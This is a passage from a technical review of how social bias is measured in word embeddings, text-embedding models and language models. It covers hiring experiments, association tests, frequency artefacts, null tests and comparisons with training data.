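Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gap in these commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Deleting the company's language about diversity made little difference.

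The models' stated reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs where changing the demographic signal had changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and none of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender.

To remove the bias, they computed directions for race and gender from a separate set of synthetic prompts. At each layer, they took the difference in means, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to a unit vector u. They then set every vector's projection onto u to the midpoint b between the two groups' averages:

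v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If men average 6 along u and women average 4, moving every vector to the midpoint puts it at 5. Deleting the component would put every vector at 0, where neither group normally lies. In early experiments, deletion left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, but moving vectors to the midpoint did not.

Karvonen and Marks applied the edit at every layer and token. It reduced the gaps in the open models to less than 2.5 points in every case and usually to less than 1. It also worked when CVs contained no names and suggested race only through a college affiliation, such as Howard University, a historically Black university, or nearby Georgetown. Colleges also differ in prestige and location, but a direction computed from explicit demographic information would not be expected to remove the effects of those differences.

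The edit slightly reduced the models' general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. This makes it unlikely that the edit reduced the gaps merely by disrupting the models.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) later found gender gaps in the same direction when it tested thirteen models on CVs. Ten models significantly favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, significantly favoured men. The study suggests that alignment training, which adjusts models to follow human values, shifts preferences towards women and minority candidates together. An association between men and technical work inside a model therefore does not reliably predict which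 gender the model will favour in hiring.

### Associations that prompts reveal

Researchers outside the companies usually can't access the internal vectors of commercial models. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, therefore adapted the Implicit Association Test to prompts. The model receives a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two names or group labels after each. For gender and science, the score is

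bias = (share of science words given to "boy") + (share of humanities words given to "girl") − 1

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that every word follows the stereotype. In a typical answer, GPT-4 assigned five of seven science words to "boy" and five of seven humanities words to "girl", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

GPT-4 had shown little or no bias in direct tests. For example, it chose "not enough info" 98% of the time when a question about two people didn't contain enough information to answer. But in the association test, eight chat models showed bias on average for 19 of 21 stereotypes. Bai and colleagues also had models make decisions. After writing profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, GPT-4 tended to suggest that Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben lead one on management.

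GPT-4 was less biased when it gave a yes-or-no judgement about one person than when it chose between two, and it usually agreed that female students should study science. Choosing between two people forces the model to assign each task to someone, so even a slight preference can determine every answer. The association test also forces a choice, so its scores measure how consistent a preference is more than how strong it is, much like WEAT's effect size.

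Bai and colleagues compared their association scores with associations in embeddings and found a correlation of 0.36 across prompts, or 0.72 after averaging by category. However, the embeddings came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, so the comparison doesn't show what was inside GPT-4. The association scores predicted biased decisions better than the embeddings did, and a one-unit increase in the score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. But GPT-4 assigned the words and made the decision in the same prompt, so the words it assigned to Julia may have influenced its decision.

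Newer models give similar results. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the test with reasoning switched on and found that this reduced some of the biases.

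### Embedding models in search and recruitment

A search engine can use a text-embedding model to rank documents by their cosine with the query, and a recruitment system can rank CVs by their cosine with a job description. An association in the embeddings can therefore affect the ranking directly. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and the job description's vector has a component of 0.1 towards men along a gender direction. Two CVs have identical vectors except that this component is 0.1 towards men for one and 0.1 towards women for the other. Their cosines with the job description differ by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which could separate them by many places if hundreds of candidates have similar scores.

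*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) treats some gender differences in rankings as appropriate, such as when a search for "ovarian cancer" favours documents about women. But for a search like "how to become CEO", changing the gender in an otherwise identical document should not change its rank.

The associations vary between models. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) found that models generally associated "nurse" and "homemaker" with women and "CEO" and "boss" with men, but differed on other occupations, and that the results depended on the gender words used. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) found that training an embedding model on job and skill data didn't remove its associations. The effect on SEAT's test of career and family was about as large as in the original model, and the effect for engineering and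 creative arts job titles was larger.

Two studies measured rankings as well as vectors. *ConFit v2* (2025) trained a system to match CVs to jobs, using data in which 72% of the CVs came from men. Adding gender information to the training data widened the gender gap in the rankings by about 10%, and by about 6% when training included more difficult examples of unsuitable matches.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested nine embedding models on 24,000 synthetic CVs. The dataset has both fair suitability scores and scores biased by gender. They trained their systems on the biased scores, as an employer with biased records would, and used the fair ones to identify the 100 best candidates in the test set.

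| | Original biographies | Names, pronouns and titles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predicting gender | 97–99.5% | 75–80% |
| Best men that the system ranked in its top 100 | 90–98% | 78–86% |
| Best women that the system ranked in its top 100 | 35–47% | 61–71% |

Removing explicit gender markers only narrowed the gap, because the remaining text still revealed gender fairly often. Keeping the original text and training the system to hide gender from a second network was less effective overall, and raised the share of the best women in the top 100 to between 49% and 69%. Real CVs are more varied than these synthetic ones, so the exact figures may not carry over.

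Measuring the vectors without also measuring the rankings can be misleading. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, compared women's and men's biographies within 28 professions. Fine-tuning an embedding model to imitate another model's outputs lowered their average cosine from 0.776 to 0.599. This drop alone is weak evidence of a large increase in bias, because the difference was unstable and sometimes reversed after Yadav subtracted the overall average vector or removed the leading principal components. The fine-tuning may have spread all the biographies further apart, including those of the same gender. Comparing the cosine between genders with the cosine within each gender would help distinguish this from a change in gender bias.

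Yadav also found that an earlier version of the analysis had wrongly treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as independent, although each biography belonged to thousands of pairs. This made a difference of 0.0046 between models appear overwhelmingly significant. Yadav's corrected test uses one score per profession.

### Dormant or unused

An association that appears in a model's vectors but not in its answers may be a risk, because a different prompt or further training could bring it out. Or the model may hold the information without using it for the task. For example, a model needs information about gender to choose pronouns, so finding that information inside the model isn't enough to predict discrimination.

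Karvonen and Marks found that models with almost no gap in a simple prompt showed one when the prompt was more realistic. In the recruitment experiment, the embedding models were not trained to prefer men, but a system trained on biased scores could use the gender information in their vectors to favor men.

Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence that information can remain unused. They tested a system that uses ELMo's vectors to work out whom a pronoun refers to. It scored 79.1 out of 100 on difficult sentences that matched occupational stereotypes and 49.5 on sentences that contradicted them. They then retrained this system, but not ELMo, on its original data plus a copy with the genders swapped, which reduced the gap from 29.6 points to 1.0. ELMo presumably still encoded the stereotypes, but the system had stopped relying on them.

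Another, simpler explanation is that the association affects the output too little for the test to detect. For Gemma-2-2B, suppose e has a length of 4 and the steering coefficient is 5, so steering raises the expertise score by 20. Steering raised the hiring rate by 25 percentage points, or 1.25 points per unit of expertise score. The average scores of women and men differed by about 0.14, so if the effect is proportional, this difference would change the hiring rate by less than 0.2 points. With 111 CVs, changing a single decision changes the rate by 0.9 points.

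A more sensitive measure is the difference between the scores the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" before it answers, because this difference can shift even when the answer stays the same. If it shifts with the candidate's gender, the association already affects the model's output.

Steering can't distinguish a dormant association from an unused one, since a large enough push may change the answers in either case. The vector e is the full difference between the expert and novice averages, so a coefficient of 5 moves a vector five times that distance, probably much further than changing a name would. Large pushes can also make the text less fluent, so Fuentes and Mueller compared several strengths before choosing one.

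The direction may also represent more than the concept it is named after. Fuentes and Mueller found that their directions for expertise, leadership, motivation and several other qualities were very similar. Adding a direction for collaboration or adaptability raised Llama-3-8B's hiring rate to 100%, as adding the hiring direction did. Some of these directions may just make the model more likely to answer "Yes". Adding them while the model answers unrelated yes-or-no questions would test this, and adding random directions of the same length would show how much any change of that size affects the answers.

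Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model uses it. If moving every vector to the midpoint between women and men closes a hiring gap, the model was probably using that information. If the gap remains, the model may still be using it, because other directions may contain it too, as they did in BERT. Removal can also disrupt the model in unrelated ways, as the Gemma-3 results show.

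Activation patching avoids unnaturally large changes by copying part of a vector from one run of the model into another. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used it to study how Llama-3-8B infers a task from examples in the prompt (*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*). They corrupted the examples, then copied a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, from a run with intact examples. This restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the other dimensions restored none. Random subspaces of the same size and subspaces from other tasks had little effect. These controls are necessary because patching a subspace can change behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace, as Tang and colleagues warn.

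For hiring, one would run the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name, giving the vectors h_m and h_w at the chosen token. With ê = e/‖e‖, the patched vector for the woman's run is

h′ = h_w + [(h_m − h_w)·ê] ê

This gives the woman's CV the man's expertise score and leaves everything else in the vector unchanged. If the difference between "Yes" and "No" moves towards its value in the man's run, gender affects the decision partly through expertise. Fuentes and Mueller showed separately that demographic terms can change the expertise score and that steering along e can change decisions, but they didn't test whether demographic terms change decisions by changing the expertise score.

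Researchers should run the patching test on several kinds of prompt and repeat it after fine-tuning. An association that has no effect in a simple prompt but changes the decision in a realistic one was dormant in the simple prompt. If an association has no effect in any of the prompts, the model probably doesn't use it under those conditions, though it might under others.

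## Ruling out associations produced by the measurement

A measure of association should give zero when the text contains no associations. This is easy to test for word embeddings by training them on a corpus whose words have all been shuffled, which destroys the associations between words but preserves each word's frequency. If "war" still scores as male after the shuffle, the measurement produced that association.

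### Shuffling the corpus

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022) ran this test on the English Wikipedia (about 1.7 billion tokens). They measured a word's gender bias as its average cosine similarity with eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", minus its average cosine similarity with eight male words. The male words occur about three times as often in total as the female words, with "he" occurring 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million.

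They shuffled the corpus five times, trained new embeddings each time, and averaged each word's five scores. They also computed a PMI measure, the logarithm of how many times more likely a word is to appear near the female words than near the male ones.

| Measure on shuffled text | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines, skip-gram | Strongly male | Slightly male |
| Cosines, GloVe | Strongly male | Female |
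| PMI | Slightly male | Slightly male |

When measured with cosines, the male lean grew with word frequency and was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. The pattern is similar for ordinary text. In a published GloVe embedding, roughly the 3,000 most common words lean male on average, which someone could easily mistake for a fact about English.

The PMI measure did not clearly depend on frequency, but its slight male skew also remained after the shuffle. Sampling noise may explain part of the skew, because the logarithm of a small, noisy count is too low on average and the female words have the smaller counts. But such noise would mainly affect rare words, and the skew appeared at all frequencies.

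### Where the distortion comes from

In theory, shuffled text should give no lean. Every PMI is about zero, so skip-gram's best solution has the same inner product for every pair, which identical word vectors would achieve, but real training doesn't reach that solution. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) followed skip-gram vectors through training on shuffled text. Rare words probably stayed near their random starting points during the first pass, while common words received many more updates. By the last pass, the vectors differed mainly by frequency. Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of method and settings tested, and also when distances replaced cosines.

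A two-dimensional example shows how this can make a neutral word appear gendered. The first axis is frequency and the second is gender, with he = (2, 1) and she = (1, −1). A common neutral word, (1, 0), has a cosine of 0.894 with "he" and 0.707 with "she", so it appears to lean male by 0.187. A rare neutral word, (−1, 0), appears to lean female by the same amount. Projection and RIPA have the same problem, because he − she = (1, 2) includes a frequency component. If "she" were as common as "he", at (2, −1), both neutral words would score zero.

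The baseline cosine also varies between models, as it did between GloVe and Google News. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compared about 80,000 words with one another and found that random pairs were more similar in embeddings from several language models, including LLaMA, than in static embeddings. Subtracting a word's cosine with "he" from its cosine with "she" removes the baseline only if the baseline is the same for both pronouns.

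### Changing the frequency of one word

Valentini and colleagues also lowered the frequency of "he" by removing random sentences containing it from Wikipedia until it occurred 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" stayed almost as common as before. They retrained the embeddings and scored 4,384 words by their cosine with "she" minus their cosine with "he". Removing sentences at random doesn't change which words are typical near "he", so the scores from a good measure should barely change.

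In GloVe, as "he" became rarer, common words moved towards "she" and rare words moved towards "he". When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler". In skip-gram, only the common words shifted. In FastText, a relative of word2vec that also uses parts of words, every word eventually leaned female. Comparisons of "African" with "European" and "rich" with "poor" showed similar effects.

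They suggest choosing words of similar frequency for the two poles, or duplicating random documents until the frequencies match. Both are hard to do for many words at once. A thousandfold drop in the frequency of "he" is far larger than the usual gap between "he" and "she", but names can differ this much in frequency.

### Rare names and regional prejudice

Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) report in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* that name frequency can produce a convincing but false result. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained word2vec on a mixture from all areas, then continued training on 500,000 tweets from one area at a time. They used WEAT to measure how strongly each area's tweets linked Black names with unpleasant words and White names with pleasant ones. They averaged five repetitions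 and compared the results with measures of racial attitudes and segregation. The table gives standardised regression coefficients.

| Controlling for | Implicit bias (IAT) | Stated bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Standard controls | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
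| Share of Black residents | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

All five associations remained significant after controlling for standard variables such as poverty, education, population density and region, but none did after controlling for how often Black names occur relative to White ones. Van Loon and colleagues attribute this to word frequency. People use negative words less often than positive ones, and embeddings group words partly by frequency, so rare names end up nearer to unpleasant words. Black names are rarer on Twitter in areas where few Black people live, so WEAT scores are higher there. Areas with more racial resentment had lower WEAT scores, which was an early sign that the measurement might be at fault.

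Van Loon and colleagues call the bias that WEAT detected a complete artefact, which goes a little beyond the evidence. With 214 areas, a coefficient of 0.06 has a standard error of about 0.07, so a small real association is possible. How often people mention Black names may also depend on their attitudes, in which case the control removes part of a real effect. A more direct test would be to shuffle each area's tweets and repeat the analysis. If the shuffled scores predicted implicit bias equally well, the content of the tweets would have contributed nothing to the original prediction.

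### Retraining with different random seeds

Retraining can only detect results that depend on chance events in training, such as the random starting values. It cannot detect the frequency distortion, which returns every time. Du and colleagues trained skip-gram and GloVe 32 times on each of three corpora. For most words and gender pairs, the intraclass correlation between runs was above 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. The training method explained 18% of the variation in how repeatable a word's scores were, and the corpus explained 1%.

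Different measures agreed less well. Across words, scores from the difference of cosines, RIPA and the neighbour count correlated at 0.84 to 0.92. But for a single word, the three measures often ranked the gender pairs differently.

*Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out that when scores vary between runs, either the measure is unreliable or the runs learned different associations. One way to investigate is to split the word lists in half and score every run with each half. If the same runs score as most biased on both halves, the runs probably did learn different associations.

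*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten versions of Pythia, a small open language model, that differed only in their random seeds. It used CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of 1,677 sentence pairs in which one sentence fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. The score is the percentage of pairs where the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher length-adjusted probability. The overall score varied by 3.94 points between seeds, but the score on pairs about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points.

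Yahia and colleagues conclude that overall scores can hide larger differences within categories. Sample size alone could explain those larger differences, since only 72 pairs concern physical appearance. If ten versions of the model chose at random within each pair, their scores would typically span about 18 points on those 72 pairs and 4 points on all 1,677.

Averaging helps with this kind of noise. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models with three seeds and found that bias scores averaged over the seeds correlated strongly with those of the original models. A fixed model can also give unstable answers. In *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), repeated runs of one prompt about gender and emotion gave scores that spanned the full scale, from −1 to 1.

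### Testing an untrained language model

Retraining a large language model on shuffled text would be very expensive, but some developers publish untrained versions of their models. An untrained model has learned no stereotypes, so it should score about 50% on CrowS-Pairs. Yahia and colleagues report quite different results for OLMo 2 1B, another open model.

| Stereotyped sentence preferred | Untrained | After pretraining |
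|---|---|---|
| Religion | 20.7% | 43.2% |
| Sexual orientation | 28.0% | 44.1% |
| Age | 34.1% | 57.1% |
| Gender | 56.9% | 64.7% |
| All pairs | 46.1% | 59.7% |

The likely cause is dividing each sentence's log probability by its number of bytes to adjust for length. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so the sentence with more bytes per token scores higher. "Christian" is three letters longer than "Muslim", so if each is a single token, the sentence about Christians scores higher whatever it claims about them.

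After training, the religion score was 43.2%, which suggests a slight preference against stereotypes when compared with 50% but is more than 22 points above the untrained score. Neither baseline is clearly right, because the effect of length may shrink as the model learns to predict words. Yahia and colleagues also correlated the model's preferences with word co-occurrence in its training data, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. As expected, this correlation was absent before training.

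### Word frequency and tokenisation

The number of tokens in a name can also affect its score. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that models give a string more probability when it is a single token than when the tokeniser splits it, and that this gap grows during training. Models that fill in blanks can instead favour names split into several tokens, because one piece of a name is easy to guess when the others are visible. *AmchiBias* (2026), which tests stereotypes about communities in Goa, therefore hides the later pieces of a word as well as the one being scored. It also checks that the model can distinguish meaningful sentences from meaningless ones, since a neutral score may only mean that the model handles the language poorly.

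In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) examined how 12 tokenisers split first names from Florida voter records. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 47.2% of those associated with White people were a single token in at least one tokeniser, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. The figures were 49.8% for male names and 25.7% for female names. Changing a name to signal a different race or gender therefore often changes the number of tokens.

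To test whether splitting a name into several tokens affects a model's internal vectors, Nayeem and Rafiei paired single-token names with split names matched on race, gender, frequency and length. On average, the single-token names had stronger links with words for promise, competence and trustworthiness, but also with words for ill health. Most of the difference came from Qwen3-4B. The gaps were much smaller in Llama-3.1-8B and inconsistent in Ministral-3-3B. Near the output, the gap for hiring reversed. The researchers don't claim that tokenisation is the cause, because they could not observe how often each name occurred in the training data.

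*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found no effect of token count when models chose between two names. The order of the names had a larger effect than gender, age, popularity or race, and models were between 2.49 and 22.08 times as likely to choose the first name as the second. If a study always lists the man first, the order effect could easily be mistaken for a preference for men.

Word frequency also affects reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. According to *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), all ten models tested gave common words higher scores when the prompt asked for the "best" thing, and seven did so when it asked for the "worst". After controlling for how positive the words were, two models showed the effect for "best" and eight for "worst".

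### Prompt wording

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested how wording affects the pronouns that six open models prefer for people with features such as long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an instruction. Most models averaged about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (no change in the pronoun probabilities) to 1 (a complete change). Prompts that resembled a bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Making gender more prominent in two published benchmarks shifted the results and sometimes reversed them.

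Some of these prompts ask different questions, though. One version asks for the first "word" that comes to mind and another for the first "gendered pronoun", so different answers are not surprising. Counting the model's choices also exaggerates small shifts. If the probability of "he" falls from 51% to 49% and "she" has the remaining probability, the model's choice switches from "he" to "she".

*BiAxisBias* (2026) used five wordings with the same meaning, and individual models' bias scores varied by 5 to 14 points. Using three different wordings changed 10.5% of the results, but repeating one wording three times changed 6.3%, so much of the variation was random. The models' ranking stayed mostly the same. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that prompting made little difference to patterns of bias about politicians, countries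 and companies. Rankings and broad patterns therefore seem safer to report than exact scores.

Rewording a prompt does not create independent evidence. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) generated 25 answers to each of 54 versions of a prompt and treated the resulting 1,350 answers as dependent when testing significance.

### A list of null tests

| Test | What it rules out | What failure looks like |
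|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the corpus and retrain, or score an untrained language model | Effects of word frequency, sentence length or tokenisation | Words still lean, or the score is far from neutral |
| Replace the gender direction with differences between random words of similar frequency | A lean that almost any direction would show | "Nurse" lies as far along many random directions as along gender |
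| Score neutral words that are as common as the target | A lean shared by all words of that frequency | "Nurse" scores about the same as the neutral words |
| Permute the group labels of the words | An association that any division of the words would give | Many random divisions score as high as the real one |
| Retrain with new seeds | Chance events in training | The sign or ranking changes between runs |
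| Reword the prompt and swap the order of the options | Effects of wording and position | The model keeps choosing the first option |

These tests complement the checks on the seed words themselves. To turn the results into a p-value, let m be the number of null results and b the number that are at least as extreme as the real one:

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

Five shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/6, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles. Random directions require no retraining, so using thousands is easy.

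The easiest way to check for a frequency effect is to compare a word with neutral words of similar frequency. Suppose "surgeon" leans male by 0.04, while 200 such neutral words lean male by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. "Surgeon" is then only half a standard deviation above the average, which is little evidence that it leans more male than other words that common. Subtracting a word's score in the shuffled corpus is less reliable, because frequency affects the vectors more there than in ordinary text.

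Permuting labels does not control for word frequency. If Black names are rarer than White ones, a random division mixes rare and common names in both groups, so the real division stands out from the random ones even if the groups differ only in frequency. Swapping labels only between names of similar frequency fixes this, if the two groups overlap enough in frequency.

A measure can also pass every null test because it is too insensitive to detect anything. *Lost in Translation* (2026) checked for this by adding a sentence to each test item. A neutral sentence changed the bias scores by less than 0.003. A sentence asserting that common stereotypes are true raised the English scores of all ten models, by 0.013 on average, but the study's permutation test detected the change in only four of them. The study therefore relied mainly on adding shifts of known size to the scores, which shows how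 large a bias must be for the test to detect it. For word embeddings, one can plant invented words with a known gender ratio in the corpus, as George and colleagues did, and check that the measure recovers the ratio.

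## Comparing the representation with its training data

To find out whether training amplified an association, we have to measure it on the same scale in the text and in the vectors. Suppose "nurse" is 1.8 times as likely to appear near words for women as near words for men in a corpus, and the cosine of its vector with words for women is 0.12 higher than with words for men. We can't tell from these two figures whether training strengthened the association, because one is a ratio of probabilities and the other is a difference of cosines.

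A correlation between text and vectors doesn't help either, because correlations don't measure strength.

### Wikipedia and an embedding trained on it

RIPA can be used to compare a skip-gram embedding with its training data on the same scale, because a formula links RIPA to co-occurrence counts. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for Wikipedia and a skip-gram embedding trained on it. For each word and each gender pair, they computed g, the RIPA in the embedding, and ĝ, the value the formula gives for the co-occurrence counts.

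They averaged both over the ten gender pairs from the Google News study. If training had fitted the counts perfectly, the two averages would be equal. They measured change as the absolute value of the first average minus that of the second, so a positive change means the association is stronger in the embedding than in the training data. In the table, negative values indicate a female association, and the group averages use absolute values.

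| | Text | Embedding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 | 0.462 |
| king | 0.058 | 0.200 | 0.142 |
| Average of 164 words gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 | 0.291 |
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 | 0.858 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 | 0.795 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 | −0.077 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 | 0.099 |
| Average of 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 | 0.197 |
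| ballpark | 0.254 | 0.050 | −0.204 |
| hormonal | −0.326 | −0.551 | 0.225 |
| Average of 200 neutral words | 0.125 | 0.119 | −0.006 |

The neutral words are a random sample of words that occur at least 10,000 times and are in neither of the other groups. Their average change is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.84), while the increases for the other two groups are highly significant. Some individual neutral words did change during training. "Ballpark" lost most of its male lean, and "hormonal" became considerably more female.

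Taking absolute values also hides the direction of the change. "Architect" leans slightly female in the text and male in the embedding, a shift of 0.225 that appears in the table as 0.099. "Doctor" also moved towards men, but it counts as a weaker association because its female lean shrank. The signed difference g − ĝ would have shown that all four occupations in the table moved towards the stereotype.

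The formula includes two constants, λ and α, whose values Ethayarajh and colleagues had to assume. They set λ to 1 because earlier work suggested it is close to 1 in practice. They set α to −1 because this value made the lengths of the gender difference vectors agree best with the theory, but they acknowledge that the true value may differ.

The main result doesn't depend much on λ, because changing λ scales all the text figures by the same factor, 1/√λ. To remove the average increase for stereotyped words, the text figures would have to be 1.78 times as large, which requires a λ of about 0.32. The neutral words would then average 0.22 in the text and 0.12 in the embedding, so training would have almost halved their associations. No value of λ makes the text and embedding averages match for both groups. A wrong α would also affect all words in much the same way, though by a slightly different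 factor for each gender pair.

Comparing words with one another avoids λ. In the text, "nurse" leans about half as far towards women as "queen" does, but in the embedding it leans about a quarter further than "queen".

The averages for the first two groups are less reliable because Ethayarajh and colleagues took these words from the analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found by searching the Google News embedding for pairs along the gender direction. Words with a strong gender association in one embedding often have one in another, so this method favours words whose associations embeddings exaggerate. Choosing the stereotyped words from a survey would give a fairer estimate.

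### Is the excess an error?

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to second-order association. A few hundred dimensions cannot store a separate value for every pair of words, so the vector for "nurse" also depends on the words that share its contexts. Suppose "nurse" appears with words for women 1.2 times as often as with words for men, but for the words most similar to "nurse" the ratio is 3 to 1. The embedding will probably give "nurse" a value between the two. This generalisation is normally useful, but Ethayarajh and colleagues call its effect on gender bias pernicious.

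However, the shared contexts are also in the text. The text figure ĝ counts only direct co-occurrence with the gender words, while the embedding figure g compares word vectors and so reflects both direct co-occurrence and shared contexts. Showing amplification requires measuring the text and the embedding in the same way, and this comparison doesn't quite do that. Some of the increase may just be the difference between a first-order and a second-order measure.

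Direct counts are also a questionable baseline because phrases like "male nurse" mention a gender that is unexpected. Female–male is one of the ten pairs, so these phrases make "nurse" look less female in the counts. Phrases like "female doctor" may similarly help explain why "doctor" and "architect" lean female in Wikipedia's counts, although Ethayarajh and colleagues did not test this.

*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) provides better evidence that simple counts can understate an association. It measured the gender associations of eight professions in Wikipedia in two ways. Annotators read passages that mentioned a profession and decided which gender each passage associated with it. A program assigned a three-sentence passage to women if it contained a word from a list of female terms, such as "she" or "mother", and no word from the corresponding list for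 men, and to men in the reverse case.

| Share associated with women | Annotators | Program |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 87% | 60% |
| dancer | 67% | 54% |
| librarian | 40% | 23% |
| pilot | 8% | 24% |
| soldier | 3% | 14% |
| carpenter | 0% | 13% |

The two methods ranked the professions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90 across all eight. But the program put most of them closer to an even split, probably because a passage about a nurse may also contain a "he" that refers to the patient. An embedding that matched the annotators would therefore appear to amplify the associations when compared with the program's counts.

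A fairer test would measure second-order association in the text as well. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) came close to this in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, using 20 years of *New York Times* articles. They represented each word by a row of PMI values, one for every word in the vocabulary, with negative values replaced by zero. The cosine between two rows measures how similar the words' contexts are without compressing the data into a few hundred dimensions. Across 2,000 randomly generated word sets, WEAT effect sizes computed from these rows explained 72.5% of the variation in the effect sizes from a GloVe embedding. So most of the differences in the embedding's second-order associations were already present in the text. This does not show whether GloVe made the associations stronger, because WEAT's effect size is a poor measure of strength.

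Another check needs neither λ nor α. If x_c and y_c are the context vectors of "man" and "woman", skip-gram's ideal solution satisfies

w·(x_c − y_c) = PMI(w, x) − PMI(w, y)

Both sides concern direct co-occurrence, and the constant log k cancels. If the two sides agree for "nurse" but RIPA is much larger than the counts imply, then training has fitted the direct co-occurrences accurately, and the excess comes from comparing word vectors with other word vectors.

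The excess is therefore not necessarily an error. It would mislead someone who used the embedding to estimate how often Wikipedia mentions nurses with women. But the full association will affect a program that uses the vectors to rank CVs, whether the association comes from direct co-occurrence, shared contexts or compression.

### Choosing a reference

An association can be stronger than in the training data and still weaker than in the world, so a measurement of bias needs a stated reference. Bommasani and Liang define social bias as the divergence of observed associations from reference associations, and compute it in three steps:

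1. Measure how strongly the concept T is associated with each group, giving s = (s₁, …, sₖ).
2. Divide by the total, so that the values sum to 1: pᵢ = sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ.
3. Compute the distance from a reference distribution q, by default Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

If 30% of the passages about engineers in a model's output concern women, the bias relative to equality is |0.3 − 0.5| + |0.7 − 0.5| = 0.4. Relative to training data with the same share, the bias is zero. Many earlier measures implicitly use equality as the reference, and Bommasani and Liang prove that several of them are special cases of their framework. The framework also works for more than two groups, such as several ethnicities.

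A distance has no sign, so it can't distinguish amplifying an association from weakening it. If women make up 20% of engineers in the training text, outputs in which they make up 10% or 30% are equally far from it, but only the 10% case strengthens the association between engineering and men.

Measurements of text and vectors can have the same range without being on the same scale, even though the framework is meant to make them comparable. For BERT, Bommasani and Liang tried two measures on the same vectors. One trains a linear probe to predict the gender associated with each passage and counts its predictions. The other averages the vectors for each word and compares its cosines with women's and men's words. "Carpenter" leaned male by 0.384 on the first measure and by 0.020 on the second, where the maximum is 0.5. The second result is so small because cosines include similarity that has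 nothing to do with gender. If the two cosines are 0.48 and 0.52, dividing by their sum gives shares of 48% and 52%, however meaningful the difference is. Such a figure is therefore not evidence that BERT weakened an association in the text.

### GPT-2's training text, vectors and output

Bommasani and Liang used the framework to test whether a language model amplifies gender associations. They compared held-out text from the same source as GPT-2's training data, final-layer vectors from the medium-sized GPT-2, and 250,000 texts that GPT-2 had generated without a prompt. Using held-out text instead of the training data itself should make little difference to the overall statistics. The table gives the differences reported in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, in percentage points.

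| | Vectors minus training text | Output minus vectors | Output minus training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| carpenter | 17.6 | −16.6 | 1.0 |
| librarian | 12.7 | −14.6 | −1.9 |
| businesswoman | 11.8 | −8.6 | 3.2 |
| dancer | 6.3 | −14.3 | −8.0 |
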